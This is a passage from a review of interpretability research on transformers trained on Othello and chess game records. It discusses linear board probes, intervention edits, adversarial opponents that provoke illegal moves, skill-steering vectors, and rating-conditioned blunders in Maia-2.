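| Trained, linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) | 90.8 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The rows for untrained networks use black and white labels. Nanda and colleagues report only 34–37% accuracy for their own untrained network, but always answering "empty" would be more accurate, so the older baseline is a safer comparison.

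The choice between black/white and mine/yours labels matters because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. This is an exclusive-or relationship, which a weighted sum of ownership and turn cannot express. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified the empty squares and guessed each disc's colour at random would be about 75% accurate. The linear black/white probes did little better.

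The linear encoding also made interventions simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Even in Othello models, probes can sometimes decode board information that the model does not use. When Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the probes were near their best there. A single-layer network also encoded much of the board linearly and played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing its board representation did not change its moves as expected.

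Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. With few empty squares left, most of them legal, it may be able to rely on simpler cues. In these positions, editing its board representation still changed its predicted moves to match, so it probably has more than one way of finding legal moves.

### Whether "mine" implies a player

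The rules of Othello are enough to explain a code built on "mine" and "yours", even though it resembles a player's point of view and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls it egocentric. An empty square is a legal move if, in at least one direction, the next squares hold one or more of "yours" followed by one of "mine". As Hazineh and colleagues point out, this rule can be stated without reference to black or white. If every disc changes colour and the turn switches, the legal moves stay the same. The relative code represents both positions identically, whereas a network using absolute colours would need one version of the rule for Black's turns and another for White's.

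Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found neurons that behave like parts of the rule for legal moves. They fitted small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the last move, the discs it flipped and the board, with each square labelled mine, yours or empty. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 MLP neurons. One pattern might be "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours, and the one after that is mine". For squares outside the centre, switching off the neurons matched to one such pattern reduced the move's probability to below 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal. The same happened in 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. In both cases the probability usually stayed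 above that threshold, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism.

The network registers whose turn it is, but the legality of a move depends on that too. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave Othello-GPT games containing illegal moves and found that linear probes could tell moves that would have been legal for the other player from moves onto occupied squares and moves that trap no discs. They did not test whether the network uses these distinctions, leaving that to later work.

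A more basic reason not to look for a representation of the player's goal or skill is that the demonstrator picks among the legal moves at random, which means β = 0 in the noisily rational model. With ten legal moves, each has a probability of 0.1, so the lowest achievable average loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, and further information about the demonstrator couldn't lower it. A move that flips eight discs is no more likely than one that flips a single disc, so a network that predicted moves as if players wanted more "mine" discs would have a higher loss. The "mine"/"yours" code also doesn't follow either player through the game, since a disc that stays the same colour is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next.

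### Games by human players

Li and colleagues also trained a network on games by people who were presumably trying to win. They used about 112,000 games, 80% of the 140,526 they pooled from two online sources. This network's most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Non-linear probes for the board state peaked at 90.6% accuracy, in layer 4, and linear probes using black and white labels peaked at 76.4%. Nanda and colleagues tested the "mine" and "yours" labels only on the network trained on random games.

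For the network trained on human games, Li and colleagues published maps of which squares affected a predicted move, but no error counts from interventions. To make each map, they changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in the human-game network, which Li and colleagues attribute to strategy, reasoning that experts judge a move by the whole board.

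That explanation may be right, in which case the network has learned something about which moves are good. This wouldn't show that the network represents a goal, because all the players wanted to win and training can build a shared goal into the weights. The maps could also be less tidy because the network represents the board less accurately. A probe that misreads one square in ten may disturb other squares when researchers use it to edit one.

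In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two networks by their behaviour alone. Two openings that lead to the same board have the same legal continuations, so a network that tracks the board should accept the same ones after both. The random-game network did well on this test, but the human-game network failed on most pairs of openings. The test is a little unfair to a network that imitates experts, because it counts a move as accepted only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, and a good imitator should give terrible legal moves almost no probability.

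In a further test, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves and had it continue the game. The random-game network still produced nearly perfect games, but the human-game network failed immediately. Networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced 10% of turns with the network's lowest-ranked legal turn, only 6% of routes stayed valid for a network trained on shortest paths, compared with 100% for one trained on random walks.

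One possible reason is that demonstrators with a goal avoid most of the states they could reach, so their logs contain less information about the world. The Othello datasets also differ in size. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, some with seven billion parameters, on both human and random games. Without prior training on text, and with 20,000 games each, the models made illegal moves 5–18% of the time on human games and 24–38% on random ones. With all the available games, the rates were about 4–6% on human games and under 0.1% on random ones. Legal moves are therefore easier to predict in human games when the sample is small, and the random-game networks do better with all the data because they have far more games to learn from.

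Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map closely aligned the activations of different models, with cosine similarities mostly between 70% and 97%. They regard this as stronger evidence than the earlier probes that the models learn a representation of the board. That is doubtful, because they did not probe or edit the representations of individual squares, and two models that stored only the list of moves might align just as well.

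### The board or only the legal moves

Probe accuracy near 100% suggests that the random-game network represents the whole board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network also relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 different labellings. If a network generalises by board, its predictions should match whenever two sequences reach the same board, and should agree only by chance when the boards differ.

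A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same architecture without Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843. Learning to predict moves made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

The boards it lumped together tended to have the same legal moves. For example, two boards might differ only in the colour of a disc that no available capture involves, and a network that predicts random legal moves doesn't need that difference to predict the next move. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks with another architecture, Mamba, to output the full board, the networks often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched the true ones exactly.

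The paper's own data also contain contrary evidence. Training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on two new tasks, from 75.4% to 95.6% on saying which colour has more discs and from 85.5% to 96.5% on saying whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half. Neither answer follows from the legal moves, so the network must have kept more information than those. The random-label test also used only the first ten moves of games. Most likely, the network holds most of the board but relies mainly on features related to legality when it generalises from a few examples. A goal that a probe decodes could likewise have little influence on how a network generalises, which is a reason to test it in new situations.

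### Inferring which rules apply

In all these datasets, the rules are the same in every game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers on equal mixtures of two games and gave no sign of which one a log came from. Besides classic Othello they used three variants:

- NoMidFlip is classic Othello except that a move flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line.
- DelFlank has a different starting position, allows any move next to one of the player's own discs, and removes trapped discs instead of flipping them.
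- Iago has the classic rules but scrambles which symbol stands for which square.

Many sequences are legal in both classic Othello and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. Each game's moves are random, so the probability that a log comes from game g is

P(g | moves) ∝ P(g) · Πₖ 1/nₖ(g)

where nₖ(g) is the number of legal moves at step k under that game's rules. The probability drops to zero as soon as a move is illegal in g. Suppose the two games are equally likely so far, and the current position has eight legal moves under classic rules and ten under NoMidFlip. A move that both games allow had probability 1/8 under one and 1/10 under the other, so observing it shifts the odds to 1.25 to 1 for classic. If the next position again has eight and ten legal moves, the best prediction gives about 0.114 to a move legal in both games, 0.069 to one legal only in classic and 0.044 to one legal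 only in NoMidFlip. This is the same kind of inference as in the corridor, except that the hidden variable is a set of rules.

The networks came close to these ideal predictions, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is uniform guessing. To test whether the networks represented the probability of each game, Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of the classic–NoMidFlip network and compared them with a baseline probe that received the moves and their positions in the sequence. The activation probes did no better than the baseline up to layer 4, but from layer 5 on they beat it, with about 90% accuracy.

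The two games share most of their board representation. Editing one game's board representation with a probe trained on the other game worked almost as well as using the matching probe. For Iago, the network evidently learned one board representation for both sets of symbols. The directions for corresponding squares were initially unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same procedure.

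Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between classic and NoMidFlip to three components. The MLP in layer 4 writes a signal about the squares where the two games' boards differ. One attention head in layer 5 passes it on, and that layer's MLP adds to it. They then steered these components on sequences that were still legal in both games. Before steering, classic-only moves had 48% of the probability on moves legal in exactly one game. Steering towards classic raised this share to 68%, and steering towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1%. Steering the next most relevant head in layer 5 had no effect.

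The mixture of classic Othello and DelFlank gave a different result. DelFlank allows so many moves that, of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in classic Othello at move 10. A longer sequence that is legal in both games is therefore almost certainly from classic Othello. On such sequences, the probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate at layer 5, compared with 99% for the classic board. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%, while steering at layer 5 had almost no effect on the predicted moves. The network seems to select the likelier game in its early layers and mostly discard the other. If networks treat goals the same way, a probe could miss a rare goal even in a network that can infer it. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games, in one architecture, and trained each network once,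 so it is unclear how far either pattern generalizes.

The rule set in MetaOthello is a fact about the environment, though it meets several of the requirements for a represented goal. It varies between games, a probe decodes it better than a simple baseline does, and steering redirects the model's predictions. But rules determine which moves are available and what each one does to the board, whereas a goal determines which of the available moves a player prefers. The demonstrator in MetaOthello has no preference under either set of rules. If it were forced to make a disastrous move, it would still pick the next one at random, while a player who wanted the most discs would try to recover.

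An Othello dataset in which players' goals vary could mix games by players who want the most discs with games by players who want the fewest. On the same board, both kinds of player would have the same legal moves but choose differently among them. Steering the model's representation of the goal should then shift probability between moves that are legal for both, whereas steering in MetaOthello shifts it mainly between moves that only one set of rules allows.

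## Board state in chess models

Most chess players try to win, so a network trained on their games learns from demonstrators with a goal, unlike the Othello network trained on random moves. Chess also has far more game records than Othello. Karvonen suspected that the network trained on human Othello games did poorly because it had too few of them, and downloaded 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many.

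### Reading the board

Karvonen trained one transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and another with 16 layers and 50 million. Both received only the characters of the game records, without the rules or the positions of the pieces. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and it scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, which has a chess rating of roughly 1300 Elo. The smaller network's moves were legal 99.6% of the time, and it scored 46%. In a sample of 100 games, each had diverged from every game in the training data by the tenth turn, so memorised games can't explain the legal play.

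Earlier work tested whether a network tracks the board by looking only at its output. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) uses a notation that gives each move as a starting square followed by a destination. After the prompt "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", the network must predict where White's bishop on f1 moves. If it predicts g1, it may not be tracking which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may not be tracking White's own pawn there. Each prompt tests only one piece, whereas a set of probes can read all 64 squares from the activations at once.

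Karvonen's linear probes classify each square as empty or as one of six kinds of piece belonging to either the player about to move or the opponent, giving 13 classes. They classified 99.6% of squares correctly at layer 12 of the larger network and 99.1% at layer 6 of the smaller one. Probes on untrained networks got about 75%. Empty squares inflate this figure, since they make up half the board at the start of a game and more of it later. Probes on the untrained networks did much worse on individual pieces. For the opponent's bishops, the F1 score, which penalises both missed pieces and false alarms, was 0.48 in the untrained 8-layer network and 0.985 in the trained one.

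Accuracy per square also says little directly about whole boards. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of boards with no errors would be

0.996⁶⁴ ≈ 0.77

or 77% for the larger network, and about 56% for the smaller one. The errors are probably not independent. A probe that misses a move, for example, gets both the square the piece left and the square it reached wrong. Clustering of this kind puts the same number of errors on fewer boards, so the true figure is likely to be higher. It can't be much lower, because 99.6% accuracy means an average of 0.256 errors per board, and at least 74% of boards must then be free of errors however they are distributed. The untrained 16-layer network averages about 16 errors per board.

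Reading every square correctly would still miss part of the world state, such as castling rights, which depend on whether the king or rook has moved before. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks of four architectures to output the complete state after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Unlike Karvonen's networks, these received the correct state as a training target. The largest networks, with 35 to 43 million parameters, output the whole state correctly for at least 99.95% of positions from unseen human games. On random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human games, they did so for between 96.6% and 99.0% of positions. On full-length random games, the best network reached about 80%.

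The board is therefore easier to get right in human games, perhaps because a network can infer positions from where pieces usually stand, without tracking them. Karvonen tested the probes on human games, so the same effect may have raised the probes' accuracy.

### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen removed pieces from it. For example, if a network was about to move White's pawn from c2 to c3, Karvonen subtracted the c2 probe's direction for "my pawn" from the residual stream at several layers, leaving the game record unchanged. The network then produced five new moves, and Karvonen checked whether they would be legal without that pawn. The test covered 5,000 positions.

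Percentage of moves that are legal:

| Network | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |

Without the edit, most moves are illegal on the altered board because the network usually moves the missing piece. The edit raises the legal share to about 92%. The middle column is evidence that the subtraction does more than make the missing pawn's moves less likely. More of the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board than on the real one, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. In Karvonen's example, a queen moves from d3 to c2, where the deleted pawn stood. Suppressing the pawn's moves would not have opened that square to the queen.

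The edit has side effects, though. When Karvonen read the board again after deleting the c2 pawn, that pawn was gone but the other pawns were less distinct. About 8% of the network's moves were also still illegal. Some of this comes from using the same edit strength in every position. When Karvonen tried many strengths on each position and kept the best one, about 98% of moves were legal. That figure is an upper limit because it depends on choosing the strength after seeing the result.

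The choice of layer matters more. When Karvonen edited a single layer of the 8-layer network, layer 5 gave the best result, with 85.5% of moves legal on the altered board. Editing layer 1 left only 7.7% legal, compared with 41.0% with no edit. Editing the last layer made little difference (42.5%), presumably because the network no longer uses its board representation by that point.

### Opponents that look for mistakes

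High average scores on ordinary games can hide failures that an opponent could provoke. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built such opponents in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves, while the network plays Black and always makes its most probable move. The attack succeeds once that move is illegal or the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. In the strongest attack, the opponent picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

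The attacks targeted 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, one for each combination of six training sets and four training objectives. Three of the sets contained random legal games and differed in size. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by Stockfish, and the Lichess games from Karvonen's work. The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second taught the rules more directly by making every legal token an equally likely target. The third and fourth added a linear board probe to the first and second, respectively, and trained it together with the network.

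The table shows the percentage of games in which each of three attacks succeeded against networks trained on next-token prediction. In the last three rows, the games start from random openings instead of openings from the training data.

| Training games | Random moves | Moves that mislead the board probe | Moves that invite an illegal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.6 |
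| 2 million random | 85.4 | 77.9 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 67.3 | 54.1 | 97.2 |
| 16 million Lichess | 10.7 | about 6 | about 39 |
| Lichess, 10 random moves per player first | 24.4 | 8.0 | 66.7 |
| Lichess, 20 random moves per player first | 36.0 | 14.8 | 78.5 |
| Lichess, 30 random moves per player first | 49.5 | 24.5 | 86.4 |

On ordinary test games, the networks trained on 10 million random games and on Lichess games both made legal moves more than 99.8% of the time. Under the strongest attack, the random-game network failed in nearly every game, and about half of those failures were wrong predictions that the game had ended. The Lichess network seems much more reliable unless the game begins with random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that imitating good players concentrates a network's probability on a few sensible moves, which keeps it in familiar positions even if it hasn't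 fully learned the rules. That fits what Vafa and colleagues found for models trained on human Othello games and shortest taxi routes.

Training networks directly on which tokens are legal did not protect them from attack. A variant of the strongest attack succeeded in 95% of games against the Lichess network trained to give every legal token equal probability, compared with 48% against the one trained to predict the next token. Many networks trained on legal tokens broke down when a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, so these failures may be due more to game length than to poor tracking of the board.

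*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) reports that a network with 270 million parameters consistently chose legal moves in situations very different from its training data. This only partly conflicts with the attack results, because an attack that lasts a whole game gives the network many chances to fail. A network that makes one illegal move in a hundred would fail in about 40% of games in which it has to make 50 moves, even without an attack.

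### Whether the decoded board affects the move

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. Their attack on the probe makes it misread more squares, but in every row of the table the attack causes fewer failures than random moves do. When the attack made the Lichess network produce an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the decoded board, errors included, only 19% of the time.

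Training the probe together with the network raised the probe's accuracy on ordinary Lichess games from 97.0% to practically 100%, but the strongest attack still succeeded in about 35% of games, compared with about 39% before. This too suggests that almost perfect decoding doesn't guarantee legal moves. Many of the errors involved pieces that could not move, for instance because the king was in check and moving them would not help. A network could make that kind of mistake even if it represented every piece's position correctly.

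These results are convincing for the last layer, the only one Balogh and Jelasity probed, but they don't rule out a causal role for the board representation earlier in the network. Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect at the last layer, but an edit in the middle of the same network worked well. Hazineh and colleagues saw the same pattern in Othello. Balogh and Jelasity also found that the change in activations that would most improve the board reading is nearly perpendicular to the one that would most improve the move prediction. But random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so this is weak evidence that the network ignores the board.

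Further editing experiments support a causal role for the board representation. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games. In one example, after White moved a pawn to e4 and Black replied with a pawn to d5, the network gave a 75.8% probability to White capturing the d5 pawn. They then subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7 and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5. White's e4 pawn has no legal move on the edited board, and the network gave almost no probability to moving it and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

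They also ran about 498,000 deletions like Karvonen's, scoring each by the total probability the network gave to continuations that were legal without the deleted piece. This total averaged 88.8% with linear probes. The probe vectors changed the network's top choice almost every time, while random vectors of the same length left it unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the direction of the edit.

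Directions from sparse autoencoders did far worse. Davis and colleagues obtained them by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's features and, separately, by comparing average features in positions with and without a given piece. Edits with either kind of direction scored about 41%. The unedited network scores 41.0% on the same measure, so the edits had almost no effect. The unedited score is this high because the network gives about 60% of its probability to its top move on average, and most of the rest goes to moves by other pieces, which stay legal when the piece that makes the top move is removed.

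Davis and colleagues blame the autoencoder's training, which rewards rebuilding the activations from few features, whether or not those features correspond to chess pieces. This explanation may underrate autoencoders. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on the sixth layer of a chess network from Karvonen's earlier study. The best of them recovered much of the board, with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. Davis and colleagues used only one autoencoder per layer in their main comparison, and others might have supported better edits. Still, neither study gives a reason to prefer an autoencoder to a linear probe for a property that researchers can label.

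### What the board leaves out

A network needs the board state to predict legal moves. To predict the moves of people who want to win, it also needs other information, such as which captures are safe. Suppose White's queen can take a knight on d5, but a black pawn on e6 defends the knight. A player who wants to win will normally leave the knight alone because the pawn would take the queen, while a player who wants to lose may capture it for the same reason. A board probe's labels are the same for both players because the position is the same.

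Features that are more strategic than the position of a single piece have the same limitation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found autoencoder features that respond when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board, and others that respond to pins, where a piece shields a more valuable one from attack. These features are useful for playing well, but they represent threats and pins that exist on the board regardless of what the players want.

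Board edits could still help show how a goal shapes the predictions. Researchers could delete the e6 pawn from the network's represented board, in a position where this changes none of White's legal moves. On that edited board, White could capture the knight without losing anything in return. A network that imitates players who want to win should make the capture more probable, while one that imitates players trying to lose should make it less probable. The deletion experiments above measured only whether moves were legal, so they can't show whether the network also uses the board to find good moves.

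Even the expected result would not reveal a separate representation of the goal, because nearly every player in the Lichess data has the same goal. Balogh and Jelasity observe that next-token training on such games doesn't distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones, because good players avoid both. Skill varies in these games, and Karvonen trained a separate probe for it on the same networks.

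## Player skill and playing style

Lichess records a rating for both players in every game, which gave Karvonen a label for skill without anyone having to judge the moves. A rating summarises a player's results against other rated players. In the Elo system, the best-known method, a player rated A who meets a player rated B should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game, each rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. With a step size of 20, for instance, a player with an expected score of 0.76 who loses drops about 15 points.

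Only differences between ratings matter in this formula, so a rating of 1600 can mean different things on different sites. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, point out that Lichess uses Glicko-2, a related system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Any such rating is only an indirect measure of β, the skill parameter in the noisily rational model, because it also reflects factors such as how well the player manages the clock.

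### A probe for the rating

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating as a number. It read activations from turns 25 to 35, because a few opening moves reveal little about skill. The probe's average error was 150 points, only a modest improvement on the 215 points of a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so always guessing 1725 would be off by at most 175 points for those players.

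Karvonen therefore dropped the regression and trained a probe to classify players as rated below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks. Because the task excludes players rated between 1550 and 2050, the two groups are at least 500 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 95% against the weaker one. The result doesn't show that the network can distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

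The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board probes peaked earlier. Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves, separately estimates skill, and then uses that estimate to help select a move in the final layers. But the last layer's activations are about to be converted into next-character probabilities. Because strong and weak players make different moves, a probe there may be detecting the predicted move instead of a skill estimate that influenced it. Skill probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen could not explain, so some of the rise in the trained networks may not come from learning.

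### The missing baseline

An untrained network is a weak comparison for skill because it has not learned to track the board, and most chess mistakes can be recognized only from the board position. If a trained network tracked the board perfectly but did not estimate skill, a probe could still use a queen left undefended on turn 30, or an odd pawn structure, to guess that the players were weak. Karvonen concedes in an early blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, that the network may be learning some feature that is mostly correlated with skill.

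A better baseline would give a classifier the moves themselves, or just the number of blunders. Suppose, for illustration, that there are equal numbers of strong and weak players, and that strong players blunder on 2% of their moves and weak players on 8%. Three blunders in 30 moves would then give odds of about 12 to 1 that a player is weak, and no blunders would give odds of about 7 to 1 that the player is strong. Classifying players as weak if they blunder two or more times in 30 moves would be right 79% of the time, well above the 69.3% accuracy of Karvonen's probe on the untrained network.

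Omori and Tadepalli built the nearest thing to this baseline. Their network takes the board position after every move of a Lichess game as input and predicts both players' ratings directly, without imitation training. On 1.2 million games, split into training and test sets, its average error was 239 points from the moves alone and 182 when it also received the time left on the clock. Guessing the average rating gave an error of 346. The network's errors can be much larger on individual games. In one, it rated the players at 1459 and 1460 when their actual ratings were 2922 and 3163.

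These errors are not directly comparable with Karvonen's 150 points because the ratings in Omori and Tadepalli's data are much more spread out. Using moves alone cut the error by 31% relative to guessing the average rating, while Karvonen's trained network cut it by 30% relative to an untrained one. The baselines differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it makes it plausible that a classifier trained on moves would do about as well as the skill probe. Until someone tests such a classifier on the same players, the skill probe's 90.5% accuracy shows only that training made skill easier to decode, not that the network combines the evidence into a single estimate.

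### Steering towards stronger play

Karvonen also tested whether the network uses this information, using two kinds of skill vector. The first is the probe's weights for "high skill" minus its weights for "low skill". The second is the mean activation in 2,000 games by strong players minus the mean in 2,000 games by weak players. The second kind raised the win rate more, so the results below use it. Each figure is the percentage score over 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0, with draws counting half.

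| Network and start of game | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In normal games, adding the vector gains the larger network only 2.7 points. This is about three standard errors, so the gain is probably real. Karvonen attributes its small size to the training data, where the average game has a rating of 1690, above the network's own playing strength. The network therefore already predicts the moves of players better than itself, and has little to gain from predicting those of even stronger players.

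After an opening of 20 random moves, however, the larger network's score without the vector falls from 69.6% to 16.7%. *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen's second blog post on the project, suggests that the network may be imitating weak players, since people who open with random moves are probably not strong. The drop might otherwise suggest that the network had learned only superficial patterns and couldn't cope with strange positions. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which fits the blog post's explanation. Adding the skill vector recovers about half of the lost score.

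Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, so random openings don't simply even out the results. The imitator's collapse therefore has to do with how it plays these games. The probe's label is not decisive, however, because Karvonen trained the probe on ordinary games, and it might output "low skill" for any position unlike those.

Steering the network to play better gives stronger evidence than steering it to play worse. Almost any disturbance can make a network play worse, so the fall to 11.9% would mean more if Karvonen had shown that random vectors of the same length do less damage. The steered networks still made legal moves more than 98% of the time, so the vector hadn't simply broken them. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much harder to produce by accident, and it shows that the network could play these positions considerably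 better than it did without steering.

Karvonen's result doesn't show that the vector represents skill specifically. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why a more closely related control is necessary. In a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, a probe found a direction for pins, and changing activations along it altered the network's estimate of who was winning. But changing them by the same amount along a control direction had a larger effect. That direction represented the broader pattern of a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen, and it was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. For Karvonen's vector, a suitable control would be the average activation in normal openings minus the average in random ones. If that control restored as much playing strength, the skill vector might be working mainly by making the game resemble an ordinary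 one.

### Maia-2 and "Playing Dumb"

Unlike Karvonen's networks, which receive no ratings and must infer skill from the moves, Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained this transformer on 169 million Lichess games to predict a human's next move from the current position and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It also learns to predict the game's result, so it is not purely an imitator.

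A convolutional network first turns the board into eight vectors, which then pass through two transformer blocks. The ratings enter these blocks through the attention queries, which help determine how much each vector takes in from the others:

query = (query computed from the position) + W·(own rating, opponent's rating)

Each rating category has its own learned vector, and W is a weight matrix. Changing the player's rating changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating does so in up to 6%.

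Maia-2 takes the rating as an input, so decoding the rating from the network would be uninformative. However, this design lets researchers keep the board fixed, change only the rating and observe what else changes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare two explanations of why Maia-2 blunders at low ratings. The first is that a low rating makes the network represent the relevant facts about the board less reliably, so it might fail to represent that a knight is under attack. The second is that the network still represents the attack, but that representation has less influence on the move.

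They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating but predicts the best move from some higher rating upward. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning probability by more than ten percentage points. They also defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check from the current board alone. Most concern a single square, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, open files and the safety of the king and queen.

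Linear probes for these concepts averaged about 96% accuracy on balanced labels, where guessing would give 50%. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Jiao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained at one rating work at another. Probes trained at the highest rating were about 93% accurate at the lowest, and those trained at the lowest were about 94.5% accurate at the highest, which suggests that the directions representing these concepts are similar across ratings.

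This counts against the first hypothesis, but less than it may seem, because the architecture makes stable probes likely. The convolutional network encodes the board before the rating has any effect, and that information stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it.

Whether probe accuracy varies with rating also depends on the concepts tested. In the original Maia-2 paper, Tang and colleagues ran a smaller set of probes, which recovered simple facts, such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen, equally well at all ratings. After the blocks that use the rating, however, the probes recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better at high ratings than at low ones. Jiao and colleagues left out anything that needs a search through future moves, so their 172 concepts exclude the kind of knowledge that Tang and colleagues had found to vary with rating.

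### Recovering the better move

Jiao and colleagues next tried to produce strong moves from the low-rating activations. They froze everything except the output layer, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, and trained a separate version of that layer for each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. They also tried steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, amplifying those most closely associated with the relevant concept, and amplified random features as a control. The table shows how often the network's top move was the best one in positions held back from training.

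| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 misses the best move at its lowest setting, so the 14.4% doesn't describe its ordinary play at low ratings. The figure is above zero because the band also includes the next category up, where some predictions have switched to the best move.

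Retraining the output layer closes most of the gap between ratings. The improvement doesn't depend on training on low-rating activations, since a layer trained only at the highest rating still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. On positions selected for other concepts, the new layers did worse than the original from the second band upwards, so they had not become better at chess in general.

Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight information that the activations already hold, so the low-rating activations must have contained what the better move required. That argument overlooks how they chose the positions. For each concept c, the new layer computes

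move scores = W_c·z + b_c

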